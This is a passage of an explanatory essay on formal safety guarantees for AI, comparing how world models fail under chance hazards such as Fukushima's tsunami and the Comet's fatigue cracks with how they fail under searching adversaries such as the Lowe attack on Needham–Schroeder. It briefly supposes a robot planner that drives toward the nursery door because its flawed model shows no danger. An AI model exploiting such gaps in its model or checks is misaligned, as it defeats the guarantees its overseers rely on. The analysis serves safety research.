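# Chance or search: what natural disasters and deliberate attacks each teach about AI safety guarantees

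## Design bases, world models and the guarantees that rest on them

A safety guarantee for an engineered system holds only while the world stays within the limits its designers assumed. Engineers give such guarantees for dams, aircraft and nuclear plants, and some of the worst disasters have come when a flood or an earthquake exceeded those limits. In 2024 a group of computer scientists proposed guarantees of the same form for artificial intelligence, based on mathematical proofs that an AI system will not cause certain harms, relative to a mathematical description of the world. How useful such a proof is depends on how the description is likely to fail, and people can learn about failure from two long records, one of accidents and natural hazards and the other of deliberate attacks.

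### A sea wall and its stated wave

Suppose a town wants a sea wall. The highest wave on the local record reached 5 metres. The engineers decide that the wall must stop a 6-metre wave, and they build its crest at 7 metres.

The 6-metre wave is the wall's *design basis*, the stated conditions that engineers design the wall for and show it can withstand. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a design basis as the conditions and events that designers take "explicitly into account", by established criteria, so that a facility can withstand them "without exceeding authorized limits". A design basis therefore includes a standard of acceptable harm. For the wall, that might be a little spray on the promenade but no water in the streets. The US Department of Energy's *Design Basis* emphasizes the specific values that engineers choose as "reference bounds of design". The US Nuclear Regulatory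 Commission's *Design-basis phenomena* lists the natural events that a plant must survive with its essential safety systems intact, including earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes and floods.

An *exceedance* is an event in which real conditions fall outside the design basis. A 6.5-metre wave exceeds the 6-metre design basis, but it doesn't flood the town because the wall's crest is at 7 metres. The extra metre is the *safety margin*, the difference between what the design basis requires and what the structure can withstand. An 8-metre wave exceeds the margin too and floods the town. An exceedance can also be something the engineers did not consider. The design basis did not cover ships, so a drifting ship that knocks a hole in the wall is an exceedance, and it floods the town even on a calm day, however high the crest is.

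The engineers chose a design wave higher than any on record and then, as a separate precaution, built higher than that wave required. Both precautions have counterparts in the AI proposal.

Margins matter most where damage rises abruptly. If the town's pumps stand just behind the wall, a wave slightly below the crest does no damage, but one slightly above it floods the pumps, and the water can't then be pumped out. Engineers call this a cliff-edge effect. SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024), an engineering firm's notice of a publication on the subject, includes the need for margins large enough to avoid such effects among the lessons of the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

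The US nuclear regulator's glossary entry *Beyond design-basis accidents* uses the term for possible accident sequences that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. Analysts still study such sequences to learn what a design can withstand. But the limits of the design basis depend on a judgement about probability, which can be wrong.

### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

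*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing can uncover faults in an AI system but cannot show that none remain. Developers now check AI systems mainly by trying them out and by asking testers to provoke bad behaviour. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, one may infer that its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles in the same conditions. That inference may no longer hold if other drivers get used to the car and start to drive more aggressively around it. The paper uses bridges to illustrate the benefits of theory. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with less than 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the forces involved.

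Their alternative, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. It must give the possible outcomes of an action in a given situation. It only has to describe as much of the world as its purpose requires.

The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. "The robot never enters the nursery" is easy to state mathematically, but "the chatbot never gives harmful advice" is very hard, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about what harm is.

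The *verifier* is a procedure that uses the world model to check the AI system against the specification, and produces evidence that others can audit. The strongest evidence is a formal proof or a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation. "Guarantee" here means one of those two, although Dalrymple and colleagues also accept some weaker forms, such as estimates that converge on the right answer given enough computing time.

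The definition also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification and, where feasible, to *conservatively overapproximate* them. An overapproximate model includes more possibilities than the world does. For example, if a robot's brakes stop it within one metre in every trial, a conservative model might allow for up to two. A proof that holds for all the possibilities in the model then also holds for the real ones.

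In the paper's formal version, $S$ is the set of world states, $A$ the set of actions and $O$ the set of observations the system can receive. The AI system is a policy $\pi$, a rule that picks an action given everything observed and done so far. The world model is a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)),$$

which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. It returns a set because the modellers may not know the right distribution, or may prefer not to commit to one. For human beings, for example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check them all, since nobody has an accurate and readable model of a person. The specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes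 or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set.

So a guaranteed-safe system consists of a policy, a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world itself is not on that list.

### A robot that must not enter a room

An example shows the consequences of the omission. A cleaning robot works in a corridor that ends at the open door of a nursery. Let $d$ be the robot's distance from the nursery in floor tiles, where $d = 0$ means the robot is inside. The specification is that $d$ never reaches 0.

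In the first world model, the command "forward" reduces $d$ by exactly 1, and "stop" leaves $d$ unchanged. The policy is to go forward while $d$ is 2 or more, and otherwise to stop. If $d \geq 2$, the robot goes forward and ends at $d \geq 1$. If $d = 1$, it stops and remains at 1. This proves that a robot that starts in the corridor never enters the nursery.

Then somebody polishes the floor, and one "forward" sometimes moves the robot two tiles. When that happens at $d = 2$, the robot slides into the nursery. The proof is still valid, and a checker would still accept it, but it assumes that the robot moves one tile at a time, which is no longer true in the real corridor.

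A conservative modeller would have let "forward" reduce $d$ by 1, 2 or 3. The verifier rejects the old policy under this model. A policy that goes forward only when $d \geq 4$ passes, because even a slide of 3 tiles from $d = 4$ ends at $d = 1$, but the robot may halt at $d = 3$ and leave the last two tiles before the door dirty. This corresponds to the engineers' first kind of caution, setting the design wave above the highest wave on record. The second kind, adding an extra metre of wall, would correspond to going forward only when $d \geq 5$, one tile more than the proof requires.

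Next a child picks the robot up and carries it into the nursery. In both models a stopped robot stays where it is, so neither proof covers this case. The modeller could add the child to the list of possibilities, but then no policy would pass, since nothing the robot does can prevent this. The definition includes the words "where feasible" for cases like this one. Either the family shuts the door, which changes the system, or the modeller writes down the assumption that nobody lifts the robot, and the guarantee holds as long as nobody does.

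Let $w(s,a)$ be the true distribution over what happens after action $a$ in state $s$. If $w(s,a)$ belongs to the set $m(s,a)$ for every state and action that can arise while the policy runs, then whatever the verifier proved for all the possibilities in the model is also true of the world. This assumes that the states record everything relevant and that the robot runs the same software the proof covers. If the condition fails somewhere, the proof alone guarantees nothing about what happens from there on, though the robot may still be safe by luck or because of a safety margin.

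The nuclear industry has separate terms for these two questions. In the IAEA glossary, *model verification* checks that a computer model correctly implements the intended mathematics, while *model validation* compares the model's predictions with observations of the real system. A proof about a policy is mathematical, like verification, so it can't validate the model. The glossary notes that models of underground nuclear waste stores, which must last far longer than any test, "cannot be 'validated' for that which cannot be observed". Regulators settle for evidence that the model is fit for its purpose. A world model that has to cover all the relevant future effects of a new AI system is in a similar position, at least for effects nobody has yet seen.

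### The world model as a design basis

The world model does for the robot what the 6-metre wave does for the wall. Each states the conditions under which the promise holds.

| | Sea wall | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stated conditions | Waves up to 6 metres | "Forward" moves the robot 1 to 3 tiles; nobody lifts it |
| Acceptable outcome | No water in the streets | The robot never enters the nursery |
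| Demonstration | Engineering calculation | Proof |
| Beyond the stated conditions | An 8-metre wave, a drifting ship | A four-tile slide, a child |

The last row gives examples from the *unmodelled region*, the situations that a design basis or a world model omits or gets wrong in a way that matters for safety. A model that gets the colour of the corridor wrong has no gap there, because the colour does not affect the nursery's safety.

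On paper, the AI proposal is stricter than nuclear design practice. Nuclear designers openly leave out events they judge too unlikely, whereas the definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover every relevant effect. A model that fully met this requirement would have no unmodelled region. Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect this to be easy. They write that a model's assumptions may hold only part of the time, and they want each part of the model to include a record of where it applies. They also give a formula for how a small chance of model error at each step accumulates over a long run, and they propose defences, including monitoring for signs that the model no longer fits.

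Some systems are harder to model than others. The paper ranks world models on a scale that runs from none at all, through opaque simulators trained on data, to models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers. For systems that deal directly with people or the world economy, the paper concedes that this may be impossible and that a machine may have to learn the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research aim and describes them as still "challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that can still be formally analysed, and cites work in which researchers could measure the error introduced by a model's simplifications.

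Proving, meanwhile, has become the easier part. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme of this kind called Safeguarded AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had dropped its plan to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the work because general-purpose models would probably acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. His successor, Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that as proof search grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She adds that anyone who relies on a proof also needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them. If machines can prove almost anything that is true of a model, then the model and the specification are where a guarantee is most likely to be weak.

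A sea wall takes whatever waves arrive, but the robot's actions help determine which situations it meets. Whether it ever crosses the slippery tiles near the door depends partly on the weather and the floor polish, but also on its own policy.

### Accidents or attacks

Two professions deal with situations outside the stated conditions. One is *safety engineering*, which aims to prevent harm from accidents, faults and natural hazards. Safety engineers estimate how often things go wrong, then add margins and backups until the expected harm is low enough.

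*Security engineering* is the practice of preventing deliberate harm. Its practitioners start with what an opponent knows and could do, and ask whether somebody could cause a failure, whereas safety engineers ask how likely a failure is.

The IAEA glossary describes a practical difference between safety and security, though it states that no exact distinction exists. Safety analysts can often calculate risk from the frequencies of random events, whereas likelihoods in security are "very unlikely to be quantifiable" because they usually depend on human decisions. Nuclear plants therefore have a second kind of design basis, the *design basis threat*, which describes the thieves and saboteurs that the guards and fences must be able to stop.

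A world model can cover chance conditions, deliberate attacks or both. In one worked example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model for a household robot covers the layouts of homes and the robot's own constraints, much as a design basis covers waves. In another, the model for an AI that translates computer code includes what an attacker can and cannot do. Dalrymple and colleagues also draw on both kinds of risk when they argue for guarantees. They cite bridges, aircraft and nuclear plants as precedents, and they warn that a hostile person may be better than any tester at finding the input that makes a system misbehave.

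Whether the record of natural disasters or the record of attacks better shows how such guarantees will fail depends on whether anything is looking for the gaps in an AI system's world model. Unlike a storm, a saboteur looks for the low stretch of a sea wall. If AI systems meet the gaps by chance, engineers can estimate how often that will happen and build in a margin. If a person or the system's own planning is looking for the gaps, a frequency counted in ordinary operation may be a very poor guide to the danger.

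## How tsunamis, floods and fatigue exceed a design basis

Engineers who treat floods and earthquakes as matters of chance measure them by *return period*. A flood level has a return period of $T$ years if water reaches it once every $T$ years on average, which makes the probability $1/T$ in any one year. If the years are independent, the probability of at least one such flood in $n$ years is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right)^n.$$

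A building that stands for 40 years has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or about 33%, of being hit by at least one 100-year flood. Many people think "100-year flood" means a flood that will never reach their house.

The formula applies to places as well as years. Suppose that 400 power stations each have a design basis with a return period of 10,000 years, and are far enough apart for their floods to be independent. The chance of an exceedance somewhere in a given year is $1 - 0.9999^{400}$, about 4%. Over 40 years the exponent rises to 16,000 and the chance to 80%. An exceedance in this example would be bad luck and wouldn't mean that anyone had made a mistake.

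In the cases below, chance mostly explains when the disaster came and whom it hit, but the figure used for $1/T$ was wrong from the start. With a correct figure, the worth of a safety guarantee would be easy to state from the return period and the number of sites.

### Bad luck and bad models

*Aleatory* uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, remains even when the model is exactly right. Someone who knows a die is fair still can't predict the next throw. *Epistemic* uncertainty is about the model itself, such as whether the die is loaded, and more throws would reduce it.

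An exceedance could come from either, but one can work out which is likelier. Suppose engineers are 90% sure of a model that gives a certain flood an annual probability of 1 in 10,000. They allow a 10% chance that the model is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall annual probability is

$$0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.00109.$$

This is more than ten times the figure from the favoured model, and 92% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. So if the flood arrives in the first year, the engineers should raise their probability that the model is wrong from 10% to 92%. The increase would be larger if the model had given the flood a lower probability.

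A wrong model also undermines the calculation for 400 stations, because designers copy each other's methods. If all 400 rely on the doubtful model above, the chance that an event exceeds the design basis of at least one station in the first year is about 13% rather than 4%.

Similarly, a proved limit on the probability that an AI system does harm covers the chance events that the world model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues let a world model return a set of distributions instead of a single one, which also covers some ignorance, but only where the modellers knew they were ignorant.

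### The wave at Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) began building the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast in 1967. According to the IAEA report on the accident, the designers set the maximum flood level at 3.1 metres above sea level, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached in 1960 at Onahama, a port in the same prefecture. The designers had no records of tsunamis at the site itself or of earthquakes just offshore, and they took the lack of records as support for their figure. They planned for the tsunami from the Chilean earthquake, one of the largest known, but not for an earthquake of that size off Japan.

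Few Japanese seismologists would have advised planning for a magnitude-9 earthquake off Fukushima. The government's inquiry into the accident interviewed several, and the Cabinet Secretariat's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* reports that their views largely agreed. Many had believed that magnitude-9 earthquakes happen where young, light plates meet, as off Chile and Alaska. They also tended to assume that earthquakes repeat past patterns, and they expected nothing above roughly magnitude 7.5 close to the Fukushima coast, based on about four centuries of records.

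Four centuries is a short record for this purpose. After the accident, the government's earthquake research body estimated that earthquakes of the 2011 type occur about every 600 years on average. If that is right, and ignoring how strain builds up between earthquakes, the chance that a 400-year record would contain none is $(1 - 1/600)^{400}$, or 51%.

Researchers were studying traces that a tsunami from the Jogan earthquake of 869 had left under the coasts of Miyagi and Fukushima. A model of that earthquake was being developed from around 2008, but the size of the wave at Fukushima was still uncertain.

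In July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion issued a warning that did not depend on Jogan. It concluded that a magnitude-8 earthquake could raise a large tsunami anywhere along the Japan Trench, the offshore plate boundary, including stretches with no record of one. Seismologists were divided. Kunihiko Shimazaki, who agreed with the warning, argued that the historical record was too short to rule out such an earthquake. A government panel on disaster planning omitted such an earthquake from its 2006 report for lack of evidence. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers had also assumed no such earthquake off Fukushima in the method it published in February 2002. Power companies used that method to set their design heights.

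TEPCO used it too, and by 2009 had arrived at 6.1 metres and raised some pump motors to suit. It also put the chance of a tsunami above its design height at around 1 in 10,000 a year, or 0.4% over 40 years. If earthquakes like the one in 2011 happen every 600 years on average, the chance of one in 40 years is 6.5%, about sixteen times higher. TEPCO's estimate did take into account the dispute among seismologists about where tsunami earthquakes could occur. It drew on an analysis by the civil engineers' society that included both opinions, but the 2011 earthquake matched neither.

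### Why TEPCO did not act on its own calculation

*TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) uses evidence from later trials to reconstruct what happened inside the company. In 2006 new government guidelines required nuclear operators to check their plants against very improbable tsunamis. TEPCO's civil engineers decided around the end of 2007 to take the 2002 warning into account. In the spring of 2008 a TEPCO contractor calculated that the warning implied a wave of up to 15.7 metres, at a site that stood 10 metres above the sea. The engineers started to plan a breakwater and a seawall.

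On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy chief nuclear officer, decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the question and to keep the design height unchanged until it answered. Makoto Takao, who managed the tsunami work, testified that he "lost heart". Takao's superior saw the decision as "buying time". Kazuhiko Yamashita, a senior manager in the department, told prosecutors that the 15.7-metre figure had made him uncomfortable and that he had thought defending against such a wave was unrealistic. He admitted there were no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers.

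Muto's decision left the water level undetermined, which caused further delay. When the head of the tsunami group raised the matter in 2009 with the manager of another group in the same department, that manager asked how he could expect busy manufacturers to work on a problem with an undetermined water level. The society's study was still going on in March 2011.

A news report that a blog reposted as *tepco knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011) describes a second, lower TEPCO estimate, from December 2008, for a repeat of the Jogan earthquake. The estimate was 8.7 to 9.2 metres at the plant's water intake, well above the design height, although TEPCO concluded that the water would not move inland.

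On 11 March 2011 a magnitude-9.0 earthquake struck. TEPCO reported that the source area was about 500 kilometres long and 200 kilometres wide. The water at the plant rose to about 14 metres.

The shaking also exceeded the design values, but the IAEA found no sign that it had damaged the main safety features, because Japanese engineers had built in large margins against earthquakes. The engineers had not built in a comparable margin against floods. The earthquake cut off power from the grid, and the tsunami then disabled emergency generators, cooling pumps and wiring at once. Three reactors suffered severe core damage. An air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept working, workers later ran a cable from it to Unit 5, and both reactors shut down safely.

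TEPCO's 2008 calculation came close to the true height of the 2011 tsunami, but its model was partly wrong. It assumed a different earthquake, of magnitude 8.3. Some researchers now think that two types of tsunami they had studied separately occurred at once in 2011, one starting near the trench and the other nearer land. Even Shimazaki has withdrawn his explanation of how tsunami earthquakes arise.

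The extent to which better oversight could have prevented the Fukushima accident is still disputed. The Japanese parliament's commission called it "a profoundly manmade disaster" in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012) and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the regulators and the government. The commission found that TEPCO had used a biased calculation to argue that a large tsunami was improbable, and had also called probabilistic methods too uncertain to act on.

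Courts have been more lenient with the state. In September 2026, the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to compensate some Fukushima evacuees but rejected their claims against the government, reasoning that regulation could hardly have prevented the accident (张, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, Xinhua). Lower courts have followed the Supreme Court's 2022 ruling that the state was not liable.

The court may be right that a wall designed for the 2008 estimate would have failed, but TEPCO had other ways to protect the plant. The IAEA points out that key equipment stood neither in watertight rooms nor on higher ground, and the generator at Unit 6 shows how much difference one working machine could make. To justify moving a few generators, TEPCO only had to treat 15.7 metres as a serious possibility while experts still disagreed about the Japan Trench.

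### What American plants found when they recalculated

In March 2012, the NRC asked every holder of an American power reactor licence for information on its flood and earthquake hazards. The operators recalculated these hazards with present-day methods. Comparing the results with the plants' design bases helps show whether Fukushima's was unusually poor.

The NRC's *Post Fukushima Flooding and Seismic Hazard Reevaluation Status* (2021) records that all of the roughly 60 operating sites in the United States had finished their flood reevaluations by January 2021. Sites where a recalculated flood exceeded the design basis needed further study. Operators at 45 sites carried out a "focused evaluation" of heavy rain on the site itself and of how well existing margins would hold against the new flood levels. Operators at six sites did a fuller "integrated assessment" of the effect on the plant.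 So at most American sites, at least one kind of flood was worse by modern methods than the design had allowed for.

That does not mean most of the plants were about to flood. Often they already had enough margin, and some of the excess was only deeper water at the doors after heavy rain. The exceedances were calculated. They resulted from changes in engineers' methods and data rather than from a chance event, and the plants had run for decades without such a flood. The NRC has explained that its rules on natural hazards evolved as new information about the hazards became available.

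Some floods also begin with another structure's failure. The NRC's *issue 204 flooding nuclear power plant sites following upstream dam failures* calls for more detailed analysis of these floods. A storm that exceeds a dam's design basis can cause a flood that exceeds the power station's too, so multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent would greatly underestimate the chance of both happening.

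Worldwide experience provides a rough check on the 10,000-year figure. If each of 400 sites had a flood beyond its design basis once every 10,000 years on average, we would expect about 0.5 such floods in 12 years. In the 12 years before Fukushima, according to the IAEA, a storm surge flooded two reactors at Le Blayais in France and the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded pumps at the Madras plant in India. Including Fukushima, that makes three cases, which is a small sample, and not all of these plants had a 10,000-year flood as their design basis. Still, wrong models explain the count better than bad luck does.

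### The Comet and its test fuselage

A flood comes from outside a structure and may never happen. *Fatigue* affects every aircraft that flies. It is the growth of cracks under repeated loads that are individually too small to break the part.

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, and in April another broke up near Naples. The two crashes killed 56 people. The first aircraft had made about 1,290 pressurised flights and the second about 900.

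On each flight the crew pressurised the cabin on the way up and released the pressure on the way down. The fuselage could bear far more than one such load. But a hole in a stretched sheet forces the load to crowd around its edges, and engineers call the result a *stress concentration*. For an elliptical hole of half-width $a$, measured across the direction of pull, with a radius of curvature $\rho$ at its tips, the highest stress is

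$$\sigma_{\max} = \sigma\left(1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{a}{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the stress far from the hole. A round hole has $a = \rho$, so the stress at its edge is three times $\sigma$. If the tip is sharper, with $a = 16\rho$, the stress there is nine times $\sigma$. The Comet's windows and hatches were not ellipses, but their tight corners had the same effect.

A crack grows faster as it gets longer. In a standard approximation, the growth per cycle is proportional to $(\Delta\sigma\sqrt{a})^m$, where $\Delta\sigma$ is the change in stress during a cycle, $a$ is now the length of the crack, and $m$ is between 3 and 4 for many aluminium alloys. With $m = 4$, a crack that has doubled in length grows four times as fast. If the true stress is one and a half times the designer's estimate, the crack grows about five times as fast as predicted.

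De Havilland knew about fatigue and had tested a section of the Comet's fuselage for it. The section failed after some 18,000 pressure cycles, far more than a Comet would make in its planned life. Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough later put a whole Comet into a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to simulate flights. The cabin burst after about 3,000 cycles, including those from the aircraft's earlier real flights, and the failure began at the corner of an opening in the cabin wall.

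The difference arose because de Havilland had already used its specimen to prove the cabin's strength, loading it to about twice the working pressure before the fatigue test. That overload permanently stretched the metal at the corners of the openings. The surrounding metal stretched too, but it sprang back when the pressure fell and squeezed the corners. The corners then began each cycle in compression, which the cabin pressure had to cancel before it could pull a crack open. This made the specimen much more resistant to fatigue. The aircraft that de Havilland sold had been tested to only about a third above working pressure.

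The company's test result was valid, but the fuselage it tested was unlike the ones in service. Ammann warns that people who use a proof need good reason to believe it concerns the system in front of them, and that warning would also have applied to this test.

The Comet also allows a rough comparison of the effects of chance and ignorance. Aircraft of the same design failed at about 900, 1,290 and 3,000 cycles, a spread of about three to one that came from small differences in metal, workmanship and use. The test specimen lasted about 18,000 cycles, between six and twenty times as long. A designer who had allowed generously for scatter around that figure would still have badly overestimated the aircraft's life.

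### Failure at the weakest link

It can look as though the pressure had searched the Comet for its worst corner. A chain under load breaks at its weakest link, and engineers use the same idea for any structure in which one local failure brings down the whole. If each of $n$ places has an independent probability $p$ of being too weak, the structure fails with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

The return-period formula also applies to rivet holes, counting holes instead of years. An aircraft with 1,000 holes, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous flaw, has almost a 10% chance of at least one dangerous flaw.

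The cabin pressure loaded every hole on every flight, and cracks grew fastest where the stress was highest. The result was the same as if somebody had inspected all the holes and picked the worst. Water likewise comes over a sea wall at its lowest stretch without anyone choosing it. A design with many possible weak points therefore needs each of them to be very reliable, even when no one is looking for them.

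Where a structure fails is often not a matter of chance, and an engineer with the right stress map could have identified the place beforehand. But strengthening that place does not change the load. Another place becomes the weakest, and breaking it takes a greater load or more flights.

### How much was chance

The timing of the Fukushima disaster was chance, since an earthquake that occurs every 600 years on average could easily have happened after the plant had closed. Seismologists' ignorance explains the original 3.1-metre tsunami design basis and the failure to foresee a magnitude 9 earthquake, but it is a weak excuse for leaving the generators where they were after the spring of 2008. By then, TEPCO's managers had a specific warning and no scientific reason to reject it, and the regulator did not force them to act.

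Chance played almost no part in the American recalculations, since engineers discovered that the old figures were low without a flood happening. The American regulator also did better than Japan's, because it made operators recheck their figures. With the Comet, chance decided which aircraft broke up first, but any broke up so soon because engineers did not know the true stresses or the effect of the overload. Organisational failure also contributed, because after the crash near Elba the airline and the authorities let the Comets fly again in March 1954 with modifications based on guesses about the cause. The second aircraft was lost about two weeks later.

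Cost influenced people's decisions, although it had no effect on the sea. The 15.7-metre estimate met resistance partly because acting on it would have been expensive, and an organisation that can choose among estimates may settle on a convenient one. Sometimes people go further and tamper with the data. Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026) concerns a Japanese company caught up in a scandal over tampered earthquake data.

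But in all three cases the hazard did not depend on the defence. If TEPCO had moved its generators uphill, the sea would still have risen to 14 metres, and the generators would have stayed dry. A higher flood barrier in Nebraska does not bring more rain, and rounder window corners do not raise the pressure in an aircraft's cabin. Engineers can therefore repair one weakness at a time and keep the benefit of each repair, and a good estimate of how often the hazard occurs remains good afterwards.

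## Indifferent, adapting and strategic sources of failure

Each repair to a sea wall stays useful because the sea does not respond to it. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1950) argued that scientists also depend on nature not responding to what they do. He described research as a game against disorganization and asked which of two devils the scientist is playing against.

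The *Augustinian* devil is named after St Augustine, for whom evil was only the absence of good. People may need all their resources to find out how this devil works, but it doesn't change once they have. The *Manichaean* devil, named after a religion in which good and evil are rival powers, is an opponent who wants to win. He bluffs, hides his methods, and changes them when somebody begins to work them out.

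Wiener thought the scientist's devil was Augustinian. A physicist can make up for years of failed experiments with one good one, because the laws of physics will not have changed, whereas a chess player who makes one mistake may lose the game to an alert opponent. Wiener also warned against suspecting nature of cheating, since a scientist who worked like a detective would spend most of the time guarding against tricks that nobody was going to play. An engineer who treats a storm as a saboteur makes a similar mistake, and pays for guards and secrecy that don't protect against storms.

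During the Second World War, Wiener had tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy pilot's aircraft would be when a shell reached it, up to 20 seconds after firing (Najafi and Galison, 2003, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). The device learned a pilot's habits from radar, but data from one pilot were of little use against another. Its predictions held for only a couple of seconds, whereas tide tables work years ahead.

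### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) drew a similar contrast for engineers, between Murphy's computer and Satan's. Schneier (2001) explains in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* that Murphy's computer makes random errors, while an opponent controls Satan's computer, which gives wrong answers that are hard to notice and come at the worst possible moment.

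Anderson and Needham took their examples from *cryptographic protocols*, short exchanges of coded messages used to establish which computers are communicating with each other. Flaws in these protocols can go unnoticed for years, even though each protocol has only about two to five messages. Researchers took twelve years to notice a disastrous flaw in a protocol that Denning and Sacco proposed in 1982, and seventeen years to find another in a protocol that Needham himself had published with Schroeder in 1978.

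The Needham–Schroeder protocol uses public-key encryption, which lets anyone lock a message for Bob that only Bob can open. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, locked for him. Bob sends back her number and one of his own, locked for her. Alice then returns Bob's number, locked for him. Each of them has now opened a message that nobody else could open, which seems to prove that they are talking to each other.

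Gavin Lowe found a way around this. Suppose Alice starts a conversation with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie opens her message, locks it again for Bob and sends it on as if he were Alice. Bob locks his reply for Alice, so Charlie can't read it, but he passes it to her. She thinks the reply is Charlie's, opens it and sends him the number inside. Charlie forwards the number to Bob, who now believes that he is talking to Alice. Anderson and Needham compare the trick to playing two grandmasters by post, one as White and one as Black, and relaying each one's moves to the other. Putting names in the messages prevents the attack, because Alice would see Bob's name in the reply and know that it did not come from Charlie.

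Charlie, the attacker, can decrypt a message, re-encrypt it for someone else and deliver it at the right point in the exchange, all on the first day. A faulty network could lose and garble messages for centuries without ever producing that sequence.

Whether the protocol was wrong depends on its design basis. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, notes that the 1978 paper assumed an intruder who could alter, copy and replay anything on the network but was not a legitimate user. Lowe's attack falls outside that design basis because it needs a dishonest user whom Alice has chosen to talk to. Paulson recalls that Needham was "jolly annoyed" by such criticism. Still, the attack works on any network with a dishonest user, and most large networks probably have one.

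Few attackers need to be as clever as Lowe. Anderson and Needham report that most security failures in banking and electricity metering came from people exploiting ordinary blunders. One large British bank wanted its cash machines to work while its main computer was busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card, but did not link the PIN to the account number. A man with a card-encoding machine found that he could write somebody else's account number on his own card and withdraw that person's money with his own PIN. He taught the method to others, and the bank eventually had to give up offline processing.

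### Four kinds of source and five questions

Wiener's book mentions two sources of failure that fit neither of his devils. One is a germ that mutates just when doctors seem to have conquered it. The other is a machine that follows instructions literally, which he compares to the charm in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*. In the story, a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. The germ does not plan its mutations, and the charm is not malicious toward the son, but both are more dangerous to a careful engineer than a law of physics is.

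Four kinds of source cover these cases better than two. An *indifferent source*, such as an earthquake, behaves the same way regardless of where the design is weak. An *adapting source* drifts towards weaknesses through trial, error and selection, without planning. An *optimizer* compares many plans or policies and keeps the one with the highest score. A *strategic attacker* wants the system to fail, studies its defences and changes its approach in response.

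The cleaning robot might contain an optimizer. If its planner scores routes by the amount of floor cleaned, the nursery adds nothing to a route's score. If its world model assumes the robot always moves exactly one tile at a time, the planner will still send it over slippery tiles right up to the nursery door, because the model shows no danger there.

Five questions help to tell the four kinds apart:

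- Does the hazard depend on the design? A tsunami is the same height whatever the wall is like, but a saboteur goes to the low stretch.
- Does the source get feedback from the real system? A thief who tries a forged card learns at once whether it works.
- Does it know the model? Somebody who has read the design basis can see what the engineers left out, and needs fewer trials to find a gap.
- Does it change after a repair? If the bank starts to check account numbers, the thief will look for another trick.
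- Does it gain from the failure itself? The thief does, since the failure is what pays out the money. A planner gains only from its score.

"Failure" here means the harm that the guarantee is supposed to prevent.

Answering yes to only one of the questions does not make a source adversarial. An embankment on one stretch of a river can raise the water at the next town, so the hazard there depends on the design. But the extra water comes whether the town's bank is strong or weak, and engineers can calculate it beforehand. A load is also not adversarial just because a structure breaks at its weakest link. Hazards can also change for reasons unrelated to the design, as when storms grow heavier over the decades in towns with good drains and towns with bad ones.

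For the purposes of a guarantee, a source of failure is adversarial if its behavior depends on where the weaknesses are and changes when engineers remove one. Adapting sources, optimizers and strategic attackers all behave this way, and *search* is the shared name for what they do. A source can be adversarial without intending harm, but intent affects how bad the result is likely to be. A strategic attacker can pick the weakness that does the most damage, whereas an optimizer picks the one that most improves its score, and the resulting damage may be great or trivial.

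### Bacteria that outlive a drug

Antibiotic resistance can look like strategy. Doctors come to rely on a drug, and then infections appear that it does not cure. Wiener wrote that the germ's new traits "at least appear" to be a deliberate attempt to send doctors back to where they started.

Bacteria can become resistant to a drug without deliberation. They multiply in huge numbers and occasionally make errors when copying their genes, so a few may by chance carry a change that lets them survive the drug. The drug kills their competitors, and the survivors multiply and pass on the change. Wiener credits Darwin with the general explanation that selection removes whatever is badly suited to its surroundings and leaves a pattern that looks like purpose.

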